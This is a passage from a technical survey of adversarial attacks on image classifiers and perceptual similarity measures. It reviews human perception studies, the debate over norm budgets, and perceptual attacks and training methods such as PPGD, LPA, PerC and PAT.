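| Measure | Correct before attack | Reversed by FGSM | Reversed by PGD | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 79.7 | 39 | 24 | 43 |
| SSIM | 80.8 | 70 | 54 | 18 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4 | 64 | 78 | 82 |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8 | 77 | 88 | 66 |
| DISTS | 91.3 | 27 | 21 | 67 |

LPIPS with AlexNet agreed best with human judgments before the attack, but after PGD it ranked only about 20% of the triplets correctly. The successful PGD perturbations against it averaged only 1.3 levels in root-mean-square size. After the same attack, ℓ2 ranked 61% of the triplets correctly and DISTS 72%. DISTS also withstood FGSM better than ℓ2 did, but changing a single pixel was enough to reverse two thirds of its correct rankings.

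The reversal rate for ℓ2 is a useful baseline because ℓ2 has no learned features to exploit. Its rankings reverse because the perturbation adds pixel error, which is enough to decide a close comparison. Reversals are also more likely when the two patches' distances were close before the attack. When LPIPS had already disagreed with people, the two distances were close and PGD reversed 99% of the rankings. The reversal rates therefore show that LPIPS is easy to fool, but they don't measure how far an attack can push its value.

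Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye that the perturbations were hard to see, but did not ask outside viewers to compare the patches again. The evidence that the changes are hard to see is fairly strong for PGD, because its changes are so small, but weaker for the one-pixel attack, since a pixel with a very different value can stand out on a plain background.

The perturbations also reverse rankings by measures that the search never used. Ghildyal and Liu attacked LPIPS with AlexNet using stAdv, which moves pixels slightly, and reversed 4,658 of 11,303 correct rankings. They kept 2,726 of the altered patches, in which they could see no change, and added 20 steps of PGD. The resulting patches reversed 43% of the correct rankings by LPIPS with VGG, 33% of those by DISTS, 26% by SSIM and 12% by ℓ2. Reporting a second learned measure beside LPIPS therefore gives only partial protection against these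 attacks.

These attacks all raise the distance, so LPIPS overstates a change that people hardly see. When a measure is used to limit perturbations, understating a change does more harm, because a visible change could pass as a small one. Croce and colleagues show that attacks can also lower distances. Their filter labels a picture as explicit or safe according to its nearest neighbour, by DreamSim distance, among 1,500 labelled pictures. It recognized 95.6% of explicit pictures, but only 5.4% after an attack with a budget of 8/255 reduced their distance to safe ones. The explicit and safe pictures were already very different, so this test doesn't measure how easily an attack could hide a perturbation from DreamSim.

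### Measures trained to resist attack

Researchers have tried three main ways to make these measures more robust, including R-LPIPS, which applies adversarial training to LPIPS using perturbed BAPPS patches, and LipSim. LipSim uses a network whose feature vector changes by at most ε when the image changes by an ℓ2 distance of ε. If the measure is the plain distance between two such vectors, perturbing the reference by ε changes its distance to each of the two images compared with it by at most ε, so the perturbation can't reverse their ranking if the two distances differ by more than 2ε. LipSim is therefore provably robust on some triplets, a guarantee the other two methods lack. LipSim trains its network to imitate DreamSim and then fine-tunes it on NIGHTS.

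Croce and colleagues start from CLIP and adversarially train its image encoder on ImageNet pictures, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They compare two existing training methods. TeCoA uses ImageNet's labels and trains the encoder to classify perturbed pictures correctly. FARE needs no labels. It keeps the vector of a perturbed picture close to the one that the original encoder gave the clean picture, by minimising

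max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255 of ‖φ_original(x) − φ(x + δ)‖₂².

The table gives each measure's 2AFC accuracy in per cent, first without an attack ("clean") and then with the reference image of each triplet perturbed by 100 iterations of APGD.

| Measure | NIGHTS: clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 3.0 | BAPPS: clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
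| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 | 72.8 | 7.0 | 12.3 |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1 | 32.8 | 53.1 | 73.1 | 7.0 | 12.3 |
| CLIP with FARE | 90.6 | 74.3 | 66.1 | 74.0 | 19.0 | 6.0 |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.5 | 74.1 | 26.8 | 15.8 |
| CLIP with FARE, fine-tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3 | 85.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 | 30.2 | 20.1 |

On NIGHTS, the robust versions of CLIP kept most of their accuracy under attack, even with ℓ2 perturbations, which weren't used in their training. On BAPPS, the accuracy of even the best version fell to about 30%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The two patches in a BAPPS triplet are often about equally close to the reference, which probably makes their order easier to reverse.

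Croce and colleagues ran several of the checks from the section on failed searches. Accuracy fell to zero with a large enough budget, more iterations hardly lowered accuracy, and the gradient-free Square Attack found no adversarial examples that APGD had missed. The robust accuracies are still upper bounds, since a stronger attack could lower them.

Robustness usually costs a classifier some accuracy on clean images. Here the cost in agreement with people depends on the method:

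- Adversarial training improved CLIP's agreement with people. With TeCoA it rose by 5.1 points on NIGHTS and 5.9 on BAPPS, and every other CLIP encoder that Croce and colleagues tried improved as well.
- Among encoders fine-tuned on NIGHTS, robustness made almost no difference there (95.4% for ordinary CLIP and 95.3% with FARE), and the robust version was 3.7 points better on BAPPS. It remained 0.9 points behind DreamSim on NIGHTS, but DreamSim needs three encoders.
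- LipSim, which comes with a proof, was 8 to 11 points less accurate on NIGHTS than DreamSim, depending on the version. On BAPPS it was at least as accurate.

Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses features that tiny changes can disturb, leaving features that have more to do with shapes and objects, which people also rely on. They did not test this explanation directly. Adversarial training also made the encoders less accurate at classifying clean images. In the filter for explicit pictures, fine-tuning on NIGHTS lowered the share of safe pictures that CLIP with FARE recognized as safe from 88.6% to 78.4%.

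Robustness is useful in the filter. CLIP with FARE recognized 92.2% of explicit pictures without an attack and 75.0% under the attack that reduced DreamSim to 5.4%. But FARE's training also makes the measure a poor gauge of how visible a perturbation is. It teaches the encoder to give a picture nearly the same vector after any change of up to 4/255, including a checkerboard that people might see in a clear sky. The distance between a picture and its perturbed version should therefore be small at that budget, whether or not people can see the change.

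## Do the measures agree with what people see?

Whether a measure agrees with people depends on what the researchers ask them. Studies have used three different questions:

- **Detection:** can a person tell that the image has changed at all?
- **Comparison:** which of two changes looks larger?
- **Content:** does the image still show the same thing?

A measure can do well on one of these and badly on another. White dots added to the black background of a digit image are easy to detect, but the digit stays readable. The 2AFC tests in the previous section asked people to compare images, but anyone who calls a perturbation invisible needs evidence about detection. A robustness test mainly needs the content to stay the same, because otherwise the classifier's new answer may be correct.

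### When a change becomes noticeable

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, directly tested when people notice a perturbation. They showed 68 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat at 299 × 299 pixels. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation one step at a time, and could step back to see the original. They submitted the image when it first looked different. Each person did this for ten kinds of change to each photograph. Four extra trials contained a sudden, obvious change, and the analysis includes only the 42 people who responded correctly in all four.

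If a norm matched human perception, all just-noticeable changes to a photograph would have the same size in that norm. The table gives these sizes for the panda, based on the median answers. Sizes are on the 0-to-255 scale, and ℓ3 is the cube root of the sum of the cubed absolute changes. In the first four rows, each affected value moves towards mid-grey by the same amount.

| Change to the panda | Just-noticeable change per value (= ℓ∞) | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ3 |
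|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red value of 288 scattered pixels | 57.5 | 16,560 | 976 | 380 |
| All three values of 96 scattered pixels | 31 | 8,928 | 526 | 205 |
| Central square of 101 × 101 pixels | 6 | 183,618 | 1,050 | 188 |
| Whole picture | 9.5 | 2,547,929 | 4,920 | 613 |
| FGSM | about 4 | 1,068,581 | about 2,070 | about 258 |
| Largest divided by smallest | 14 | 285 | 9.4 | 3.3 |

ℓ3 comes closest to giving the five changes the same size, though the largest value is still more than three times the smallest. Sen and colleagues reached the same result with all their data. They calculated how much each measure varied across the just-noticeable images, and the pixel 3-norm varied least. This is weak grounds for making ℓ3 the new standard, because the best value of p depends on which kinds of change the researchers include.

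Other results conflict with every norm. On the cat, changing 288 scattered red values became noticeable at a median of 62 levels, but changing 288 red values around the eyes became noticeable at 37. Two changes that alter the same number of values by the same amount have the same size in every norm, so no norm can explain this difference. On the panda, people noticed a change to the central square at 6 levels and a change to the whole picture only at 9.5, although no norm makes a change smaller when it covers more pixels. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white fur.

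Many people never noticed a change of 128 levels in a single red value. Its ℓ∞ size is 32 times the usual ImageNet budget.

SSIM, earth mover's distance (another name for Wasserstein distance) and the features of a neural network didn't fit people's answers either. The earth mover's distance in this study compares histograms of pixel values, so it ignores where in the picture a change occurs, unlike the measure Wong and colleagues used for their attack, which moves light between neighbouring pixels. The network features came from the last hidden layer of Inception v3, the network that the FGSM and PGD perturbations were designed to fool. On the macaw, the just-noticeable PGD image had a median feature distance of 13.6, compared with 1.8 for scattered red values. An attack on a network is likely to change that network's features a lot, so this result is weak evidence about features from other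 networks. The study did not include LPIPS.

Viewers began to notice the FGSM perturbation of the panda at about 4 levels per value, which is the usual ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet. They began to notice the PGD perturbation of the macaw at a root-mean-square change of about 2 levels, which is what an ℓ2 budget of 3.0 allows in a picture of 224 × 224 pixels. Each figure is a median for a single photograph, and viewers could switch back and forth between the original and perturbed versions. Even so, both figures are much lower than the 15 levels at which Luo and colleagues, judging by eye, first saw sign perturbations.

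### A brief look at two pictures

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, gave people less opportunity to compare the pictures. They repeated Zhang and colleagues' same-or-different test, which shows each picture for one second with a short blank screen in between, but used adversarial perturbations instead of ordinary distortions. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, using pictures from 100 ImageNet classes and seven kinds of attack.

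The table shows how often people answered "different" for six of the attacks, with each attack's limit in brackets. The last two attacks limit the perturbation by LPIPS distance instead of a norm, and the next section explains how they work.

| Attack | Small limit | Medium limit | Large limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 7% (2/255) | 11% (4/255) | 39% (8/255) |
| ℓ2 | 8% (2.4) | 12% (4.7) | 51% (9.4) |
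| StAdv, which moves pixels slightly | 8% (0.025) | 17% (0.05) | 37% (0.1) |
| ReColorAdv, which changes colours | 14% (0.03) | 42% (0.06) | 75% (0.12) |
| PPGD | 7% (0.25) | 9% (0.5) | 25% (1) |
| LPA | 14% (0.25) | 27% (0.5) | 45% (1) |

People also answered "different" for 4.1% of identical pairs. After correcting for these false alarms, they noticed the ℓ∞ perturbations in about 7% of cases at 4/255 and 36% at 8/255.

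Most people missed a change of 4/255 in this test, while the median viewer in the study by Sen and colleagues could just see an FGSM perturbation of that size. The blank screen probably explains much of the difference, because switching directly between two versions makes even a faint change flicker. The perturbations also differed, since Laidlaw and colleagues made theirs against classifiers trained to resist each attack. Anyone who claims that 4/255 is imperceptible should therefore state how people viewed the pictures. At 8/255, the claim is hard to defend for ImageNet pictures under either procedure.

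### Which network to use for LPIPS

Laidlaw and colleagues used the same answers to compare different networks for computing LPIPS. For each network, they correlated the average LPIPS distance for each attack and limit with the share of people who answered "different". An AlexNet trained on ImageNet did best, with a correlation of 0.94, and an ordinary ResNet-50 did nearly as well. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS matched the answers better than ℓ2 did.

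The 0.94 is good evidence that LPIPS can rank groups of adversarial images roughly correctly. It doesn't show that LPIPS can predict whether people will notice the change in a particular image, because averaging hides differences between images. The comparison also includes three strengths of each attack, and a stronger attack usually raises both the LPIPS distance and the share of people who notice the change.

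An evaluator can't tell how visible perturbations are from the LPIPS limit alone. With the same limit of 0.5, people noticed the perturbations in 27% of the LPA images but only 9% of the PPGD images. LPA may come closer to the limit on average, which would explain part of the gap.

These limits are also on a different scale from the LPIPS values in the previous section. Laidlaw and colleagues give every channel the same weight and take the square root of the sum, so a distance of 0.5 in their study does not correspond to 0.5 in the original LPIPS.

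### Choosing the closest picture

In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) asked 20 students and researchers to compare altered pictures with the originals. Each person saw an original with up to 20 altered versions and picked the five that looked closest to it. The ten originals came from a traffic-sign dataset and CIFAR-10. On average, a person's choices differed from the group's average by 0.73 picks out of five. The five versions closest to the original in ℓ1 distance differed from it more, by 1.18 picks.

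Salamati and colleagues conclude that people agree with one another and that ℓ1 ranks images differently. The first conclusion has more support than the second. ℓ1 matched nearly four of the five picks, less than half a pick fewer than an individual person did. Each person's answers also counted toward the group average, which made individuals look slightly closer to it.

Zhang and colleagues' much larger 2AFC test is better evidence that norms rank changes differently from people, although it covered only ordinary distortions.

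Salamati and colleagues also put people inside the search. In each round, a person saw altered images that already fooled the classifier and picked the ones closest to the original. An evolutionary algorithm used these choices to generate the next set, so no one had to turn human perception into a formula with a gradient. In one setting, the person had to choose 180 times for a single image, which shows why researchers normally use a computed measure. Salamati and colleagues thought the results were closer to the originals than those from an ℓ1 search, but they did not test this with other viewers.

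### Judging without the original

In all these studies, people could see the original, but someone checking images in practice may not have it. An altered picture then only has to look like a real photograph to go unnoticed.

Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, tested this with two attacks that make large changes. One recolours parts of a picture with a network trained to colour grey photographs. The other adds texture from a picture of the target class. On Mechanical Turk, 598 people saw pairs of pictures, one altered and one not, for three seconds and picked the more realistic one. If people can't tell the difference, they pick the altered picture 50% of the time.

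| Attack | How often people picked the altered picture |
|---|---|
| Repeated sign steps (basic iterative method) | 50.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 49.7% |
| StAdv | 47.0% |
| Recolouring, four settings | 42.7% to 47.6% |
| Added texture, four settings | 40.6% to 43.3% |

The recoloured and textured pictures were harder to spot than one would expect from their large norms, but people were not entirely fooled. The score of 43.3% is consistent with people recognizing the altered picture in about 13% of pairs and guessing in the rest.

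These results are consistent with the detection studies, because people may easily notice that an umbrella has changed from red to blue when they see both versions, yet find the blue one natural. So an altered image doesn't have to be close to the original if the aim is only to produce a believable photograph.

### When the picture shows something else

A small distance doesn't guarantee that the content is unchanged, either. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) tested this with people, using pictures from MNIST and CIFAR-10. As Sen and colleagues summarize the study, people could put two altered versions of a picture in different categories even though both were equally far from the original in ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞. So no single limit in these norms can separate changes that preserve the content from changes that don't.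 The study tested how people categorize very small pictures, so it doesn't show when they would notice a change in an ordinary photograph.

Distances between unmodified digits show the same problem. Goodfellow (2018), in the slides *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for the closest pairs of MNIST digits from different classes. One pair, a 7 and a 9, had an ℓ1 distance of 19.9 and an ℓ2 distance of 3.21. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.25 gives an ℓ1 distance of 196 and an ℓ2 distance of 7, although people can still read the result. By both norms, the 7 is therefore closer to the 9 than to a readable copy of itself with this much noise.

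ℓ∞ gets this case right. The 7 and the 9 are 0.996 apart, compared with 0.25 for the noisy copy. Goodfellow treats a norm as a way of deciding which images should share a label, and he finds ℓ∞ better for this purpose here. He adds that ℓ0 and ℓ1 can do better in other cases, so this example alone doesn't settle which norm is best.

ℓ∞ fails for some CIFAR-10 images too, even within the standard budget. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a model that reached 74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. They then ran a small study in which people classified the perturbed images that had fooled it. From the answers, they estimate that people would reach only about 90% accuracy on the perturbed test set. They attribute the remaining errors to invalid images, meaning ones that no longer fit their original label.

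The best model was wrong on 26% of the test images. If people read all the images it got right correctly, an overall human error of 10% would mean that they disagreed with the original label on nearly two fifths of the images the model got wrong. A substantial share of the model's measured failures may therefore not be real failures.

The exact share is uncertain because the study was small. CIFAR-10 pictures are also tiny, and some are hard to recognize even before an attack. The perturbations came from attacks on an unusually robust model, and such attacks may have to change an object's visible shape more than attacks on an ordinary model do. A new test is needed before applying the 90% figure to ImageNet or to less robust models.

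The model's robust accuracy is 74% and people's is 90%, so most of the model's shortfall from 100% comes from images that people read correctly and the model doesn't. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* also reports persistent gaps between human and machine vision. But 100% is the wrong target at this budget, because a model would have to keep the old label on images that now show something else. Bartoldson and colleagues' extrapolation from how robustness grows with model size and training also levels off at about 90%.

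### The dispute over norm budgets

Researchers disagree about whether robustness within a norm budget is worth measuring. Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that these budgets don't describe real attackers. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) lists attacks that fall outside them, including fake eyeglasses, stickers and 3D-printed objects. It also argues that testing against any single, simply defined kind of perturbation is probably not enough.

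A personal essay, *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review*, compares the practice to looking for a key only under a streetlight. It adds that an attacker can try unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong, and that most defences make this easier because they lower accuracy on such pictures.

Defenders of norm budgets reply that a budget defines a precise test that a robust model must at least pass. A small perturbation that preserves the content should not change the model's answer, whether or not a real attacker would use it.

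Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments provide evidence for both sides. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three ResNet-50 models on 100 ImageNet classes, with each attack at the medium limit from the study with people. The last column counts only images that the model classified correctly under all five attacks, the fifth of which alters the data in a JPEG file.

| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | All five attacks |
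|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Against ℓ∞ perturbations | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| Against ℓ2 perturbations | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |

The critics are right that passing one test is little evidence that a model will pass the others. The model trained against ℓ∞ perturbations was 55.7% accurate under that kind of attack but only 4.6% accurate when the attack moved pixels slightly. It also misclassified 18.3% of unaltered pictures, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary model, so an attacker who only tried unaltered pictures would succeed more often against it.

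The complaint about clean accuracy is weaker on CIFAR-10 than it was in 2018, because the leading RobustBench model is now only about one percentage point less accurate on clean images than an ordinary model. The complaint still holds on harder datasets.

Training against perturbations bounded in one norm can also give partial protection against attacks that the norm doesn't cover, depending on which norm is used. In the table, the model trained against ℓ2 perturbations kept 22.8% accuracy under StAdv and 31.2% under ReColorAdv, while the ordinary model kept almost none.

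Salamati and colleagues tested MNIST networks trained to withstand ℓ∞ perturbations. For a network trained with a budget of 0.1, FGSM with the same budget succeeded on 10% of the images, while their evolutionary search succeeded on 73.3%. The search had no ℓ∞ limit, and any misclassified image that people could still read counted as a success. The result supports the critics' point that a claim of robustness within a budget leaves out many errors that people would consider obvious, but it doesn't refute the claim itself.

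The failed defences described earlier are the strongest evidence that precise budgets are useful. Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues could refute the published claims because each included a norm, a budget and an accuracy. A claim of robustness to "realistic" changes would have been much harder to test. But a budget's precision doesn't show that it was the right choice. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms. About half of those 27 did so because earlier papers had, and none gave evidence that the norm matched human perception.

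The reply also depends on the image's content staying the same. The change can be visible, so the finding that people often notice perturbations of 8/255 does not refute the reply. Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images are a more serious problem, because a model that changes its answer on one of them may be right. At budgets where such images occur, a failed test shows a fault in the model only if people still give the perturbed image its original label.

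## Searching under a perceptual distance

Searching within a norm budget is easy because, for each ℓp norm, one rule gives the best short step and another gives the nearest permitted perturbation when a step goes too far. SSIM, CIEDE2000 and LPIPS have no such rules. The images within a given LPIPS distance of a photograph form a set whose shape depends on the photograph. The set isn't convex, so a straight line between two permitted images can pass through excluded ones. The search also needs the gradient of the distance, which takes extra forward and backward passes if a neural network computes the distance.

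### A colour distance in the objective

One solution is to drop the limit and add the distance to the objective, as Carlini and Wagner did with the ℓ2 length. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, did this with CIEDE2000. In their example, random noise of up to 15 levels on a patch of vivid green is visible when added to the green channel but not when added to the blue. A search that accounts for this can make larger changes where people are less likely to see them.

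CIEDE2000 gives one colour difference ΔE per pixel. Zhao and colleagues take the Euclidean length of the list of these differences as the distance D between two images. Their first attack, PerC-C&W, puts D in place of the squared ℓ2 length:

minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ).

The rest of the Carlini–Wagner attack stays the same, including the slow binary search over c. Their second attack, PerC-AL, has no c and takes one of two steps in each iteration:

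- If the image doesn't yet cause the error, PerC-AL follows the gradient of the classification loss.
- If it does, PerC-AL follows the gradient that lowers D.

The step lengths shrink during the run, from 1 to 0.01 for the first kind of step and from 0.5 to 0.05 for the second. PerC-AL rounds every image to whole colour levels and returns the successful image with the smallest D. Like DDN, it crosses the decision boundary repeatedly. But DDN shrinks all parts of a perturbation by the same factor, while PerC-AL can shrink a visible tint on grey and leave blue noise on vivid green almost unchanged.

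Zhao and colleagues tested the attacks against Inception v3 on 1,000 photographs of 299 × 299 pixels. The table shows their targeted results with the most iterations. Every attack succeeded on every image. The ℓ2 lengths appear to be calculated from pixel values between 0 and 1, and the ℓ∞ sizes from values between 0 and 255.

| Attack | Iterations | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Colour distance D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
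| Repeated sign steps | varies | 2.51 | **1.59** | 318 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 9 × 1,000 | 0.92 | 8.45 | 114 |
| DDN | 1,000 | **0.82** | 7.62 | 112 |
| PerC-C&W | 9 × 1,000 | 1.22 | 15.57 | 68 |
| PerC-AL | 1,000 | 1.13 | 17.04 | **57** |

PerC-AL had half the colour distance of DDN, although its largest change was more than twice as big. It was also much faster than PerC-C&W, reaching a D of 69 in 100 iterations, about what PerC-C&W reached in 9,000. With only 3 × 100 iterations, PerC-C&W had a D of 150, hardly better than the 160 of the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack.

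Dividing these distances by 299, the square root of the number of pixels, gives a root-mean-square ΔE per pixel of 0.37 for DDN and 0.19 for PerC-AL. Both are below 1, the level under which *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* describes a colour difference as generally imperceptible, so a typical pixel's change was invisible with either attack. The difference between the attacks could still matter in the few places where the changes are largest, which an average does not show.

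Zhao and colleagues expect little visible benefit when perturbations are this small. They see more benefit when the attack must cause a confident error, with the wrong logit exceeding the correct one by 40. In that test, the perceptual distance per pixel was 0.80 for DDN and 0.39 for PerC-AL. The PerC images also survived JPEG compression better than images from the attacks that PerC builds on, probably because PerC changed the pixel values more. Neither PerC attack hides its changes well in smooth areas with little colour, such as a grey wall.

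One version of PerC-AL also takes texture into account by giving each pixel's colour difference less weight where the neighbouring pixels vary a lot. This moves the changes out of smooth areas and into patterned ones, but Zhao and colleagues show this only on an example picture.

*Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) searches in CIELAB, a colour space in which the ordinary ℓ2 distance between two pixels roughly matches the perceived difference. The colour limit is therefore a limit on a norm, which is easy to handle and adds little computation. However, CIEDE2000 matches human judgments of colour more closely than ℓ2 distance in CIELAB does.

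### Finding the best step under LPIPS

Laidlaw and colleagues instead kept the limit and approximated the two missing rules. In their version of LPIPS, a network maps an image x to a vector of normalized features φ(x), and the distance between images x and x′ is the Euclidean length of φ(x) − φ(x′). Their attack, Perceptual PGD (PPGD), alternates between a step and a projection, as ordinary PGD does.

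For the step, PPGD treats both the loss and the features as linear around the current image. If g is the gradient of the loss and J is the table of rates at which each feature changes with each pixel, a short step δ raises the loss by about g·δ and changes the features by about Jδ. The squared distance is then a quadratic function of δ, and the best step of LPIPS size η solves

maximise g·δ over δ, subject to ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η.

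The solution is δ = η · v / ‖Jv‖₂, where v satisfies JᵀJv = g.

In the two-pixel linear model, the loss gradient is g = (−3, 4), so darkening the first pixel and brightening the second both raise the loss. Suppose the LPIPS features react four times as strongly to the second pixel as to the first. Then v = (−3, 0.25), and a step along v of LPIPS size 0.1 is about (−0.095, +0.008), which lowers the score by 0.32. A step along g of the same LPIPS size lowers it by only 0.15, because it mostly changes the second pixel, to which LPIPS is more sensitive.

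For an ImageNet picture, JᵀJ has about 23 billion entries, too many to solve for v directly. PPGD instead uses the conjugate gradient method, which only needs the product of JᵀJ with one vector at a time. To compute JᵀJu for a vector u, PPGD moves the image slightly along u and measures how the features change, which gives Ju. A backward pass then multiplies the result by Jᵀ. Laidlaw and colleagues stop after five rounds, so the step is approximate.

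For the projection, let r be the amount by which the image exceeds the LPIPS limit. PPGD repeats

x′ ← x′ − (r + 0.01) · ∇r / ‖∇r‖₂²

until r is no longer positive, which usually takes two or three rounds. This is the DeepFool step, aimed at the edge of the permitted set instead of the decision boundary. A simpler method moves the image straight back towards the original and uses bisection to find where it meets the limit. That point is permitted, but generally not the nearest one. In a test on one robust model, PPGD left an accuracy of 28.7% with the first projection and 45.2% with the second, so a crude projection can make a model look much more robust than it is.

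### A penalty that starts at the limit

The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) of Laidlaw and colleagues avoids most of this work. It allows the image to leave the permitted set during the search, but penalizes it for doing so:

maximise L(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x′, x) − ε) over x′,

where L is the logit difference and d the LPIPS distance. In the Carlini–Wagner objective the loss stops mattering once the error is reached, while distance always counts. In LPA the distance doesn't count until it exceeds ε, and the search always tries to make the error larger.

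The constant λ must be large enough to stop the search at the limit. Suppose that near the limit the loss rises by 5 per unit of movement and LPIPS by 2. With λ = 1, moving past the limit still gains 5 − 2 = 3 per unit, so the search keeps going. With λ = 10, it loses 10 × 2 − 5 = 15 per unit, so the search turns back. LPA starts at λ = 0.01 and runs five rounds, multiplying λ by 10 whenever a round ends outside the limit. If the last image is still outside, LPA projects it back as PPGD does.

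Each step follows the gradient of this objective. LPA chooses the step's length by moving the image a short way along the gradient, measuring the change in LPIPS and scaling the step to the intended LPIPS size. According to the paper's formulas, LPA needs about 1,000 passes per image with 40 steps per round and AlexNet computing LPIPS. PPGD with 40 steps needs about as many, so the amount of computation does not explain the difference in their results.

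The table shows success rates on 100 ImageNet classes, with the limits in brackets. Each attack ran on a ResNet-50 trained to resist that kind of attack. The rates include images that the model misclassified without any attack.

| Attack | Small limit | Medium limit | Large limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 30.4% (2/255) | 44.3% (4/255) | 55.7% (8/255) |
| ℓ2 | 40.6% (2.4) | 59.0% (4.7) | 88.5% (9.4) |
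| PPGD | 47.9% (0.25) | 68.6% (0.5) | 91.8% (1) |
| LPA | 76.5% (0.25) | 98.4% (0.5) | 100% (1) |

PPGD and LPA have the same limits, so their rows are directly comparable. At a limit of 0.5, PPGD found no error on about 30% of the images where LPA found one. An evaluator who relied on PPGD would have badly overestimated robustness under LPIPS. LPA's figures are also upper bounds on robustness, and they have not been checked here with an independent attack like the one AutoAttack provides for norms.

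### Training against LPIPS-bounded attacks

A model trained on one kind of perturbation often fails on another. Laidlaw and colleagues reasoned that many kinds of hard-to-see change have a small LPIPS distance, so training on LPIPS-bounded perturbations might cover them all. Their perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is ordinary adversarial training with an LPIPS limit instead of a norm limit. To save time, it uses a shortened version of LPA that runs only one round, raises λ from 1 to 10 during that round and skips the projection. Some training images therefore exceed the limit, which is acceptable in training but would invalidate a test.

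LPIPS needs a network to supply the features. PAT can use either a separate AlexNet or the network being trained. When it uses the latter, the measure changes as the network learns. The table gives percentage accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes at the medium limits. None of the PAT models was trained on the five attacks in the middle columns.

| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColorAdv | All five | LPA |
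|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against ℓ2 perturbations | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| PAT with AlexNet | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 |
| PAT with its own features | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

On unattacked images and under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and JPEG attacks, PAT with AlexNet did about as well as ℓ2 training. It did much better when the attack moved pixels (StAdv) or changed colours (ReColorAdv). This is the clearest evidence for PAT, because it improved on those two attacks without doing notably worse elsewhere. The model trained on ℓ∞ perturbations still did better against them, though.

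On CIFAR-10 the trade-off was less favourable. PAT with its own features was 21.9% accurate under all four attacks. A model trained on the worst of those attacks for each image was about as accurate under them (21.4%) and more accurate on clean images (84.0% against 82.4%), but PAT took about a quarter of the time to train. Using AlexNet's features instead raised PAT's accuracy under all four attacks to 27.8% but lowered its clean accuracy to 71.6%. Under ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, both PAT models were about 20 percentage points less accurate than a model trained against perturbations of that size.

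PAT's training on CIFAR-10 did not include the types of attack used in the tests, but it did include perturbations nearly as large. Measured with AlexNet, the test perturbations had an average LPIPS distance of 1.13, and PAT with AlexNet used a limit of 1.0 in training. When Laidlaw and colleagues lowered that limit to 0.7, accuracy under all four attacks fell from 27.8% to 16.7%. Size also seems to explain why PAT with AlexNet resisted StAdv better than a model trained on StAdv itself (64.5% against 53.9%). Doubling the limit in StAdv training raised that model's accuracy to 76.1%.

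PAT improves robustness to other attacks. Its main weakness is that LPA still made the PAT models misclassify nearly every image, as the last column of the ImageNet table shows.

### Combining existing attacks

A perceptual measure can also put different kinds of change on one scale. A small rotation has a large norm, so no norm budget allows a fair comparison between rotation and faint noise. In *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) measured both with LPIPS and SSIM, and combined pixel noise with spatial changes in one attack. They prove that the combination can produce images that neither kind of change can alone, and report that combined attacks caused far more errors than single ones at the same perceptual distortion.

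Combining two kinds of change can lower the correct class's lead more than either does alone at the same LPIPS distance. Suppose noise and a slight shift each lower the lead by 0.3 at some distance. If they affect unrelated features, their combined distance is the square root of the sum of their squared distances, so using both at 71% of full strength gives the same total distance. If their effects on the score add up, together they lower the lead by 0.42.

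Jordan and colleagues also found that trained networks resisted only the classes of perturbation they were trained on. Models trained with PAT, however, gained robustness to kinds of change they had never seen, possibly because an LPIPS limit covers a much wider range of changes than the individual attacks that Jordan and colleagues combined.

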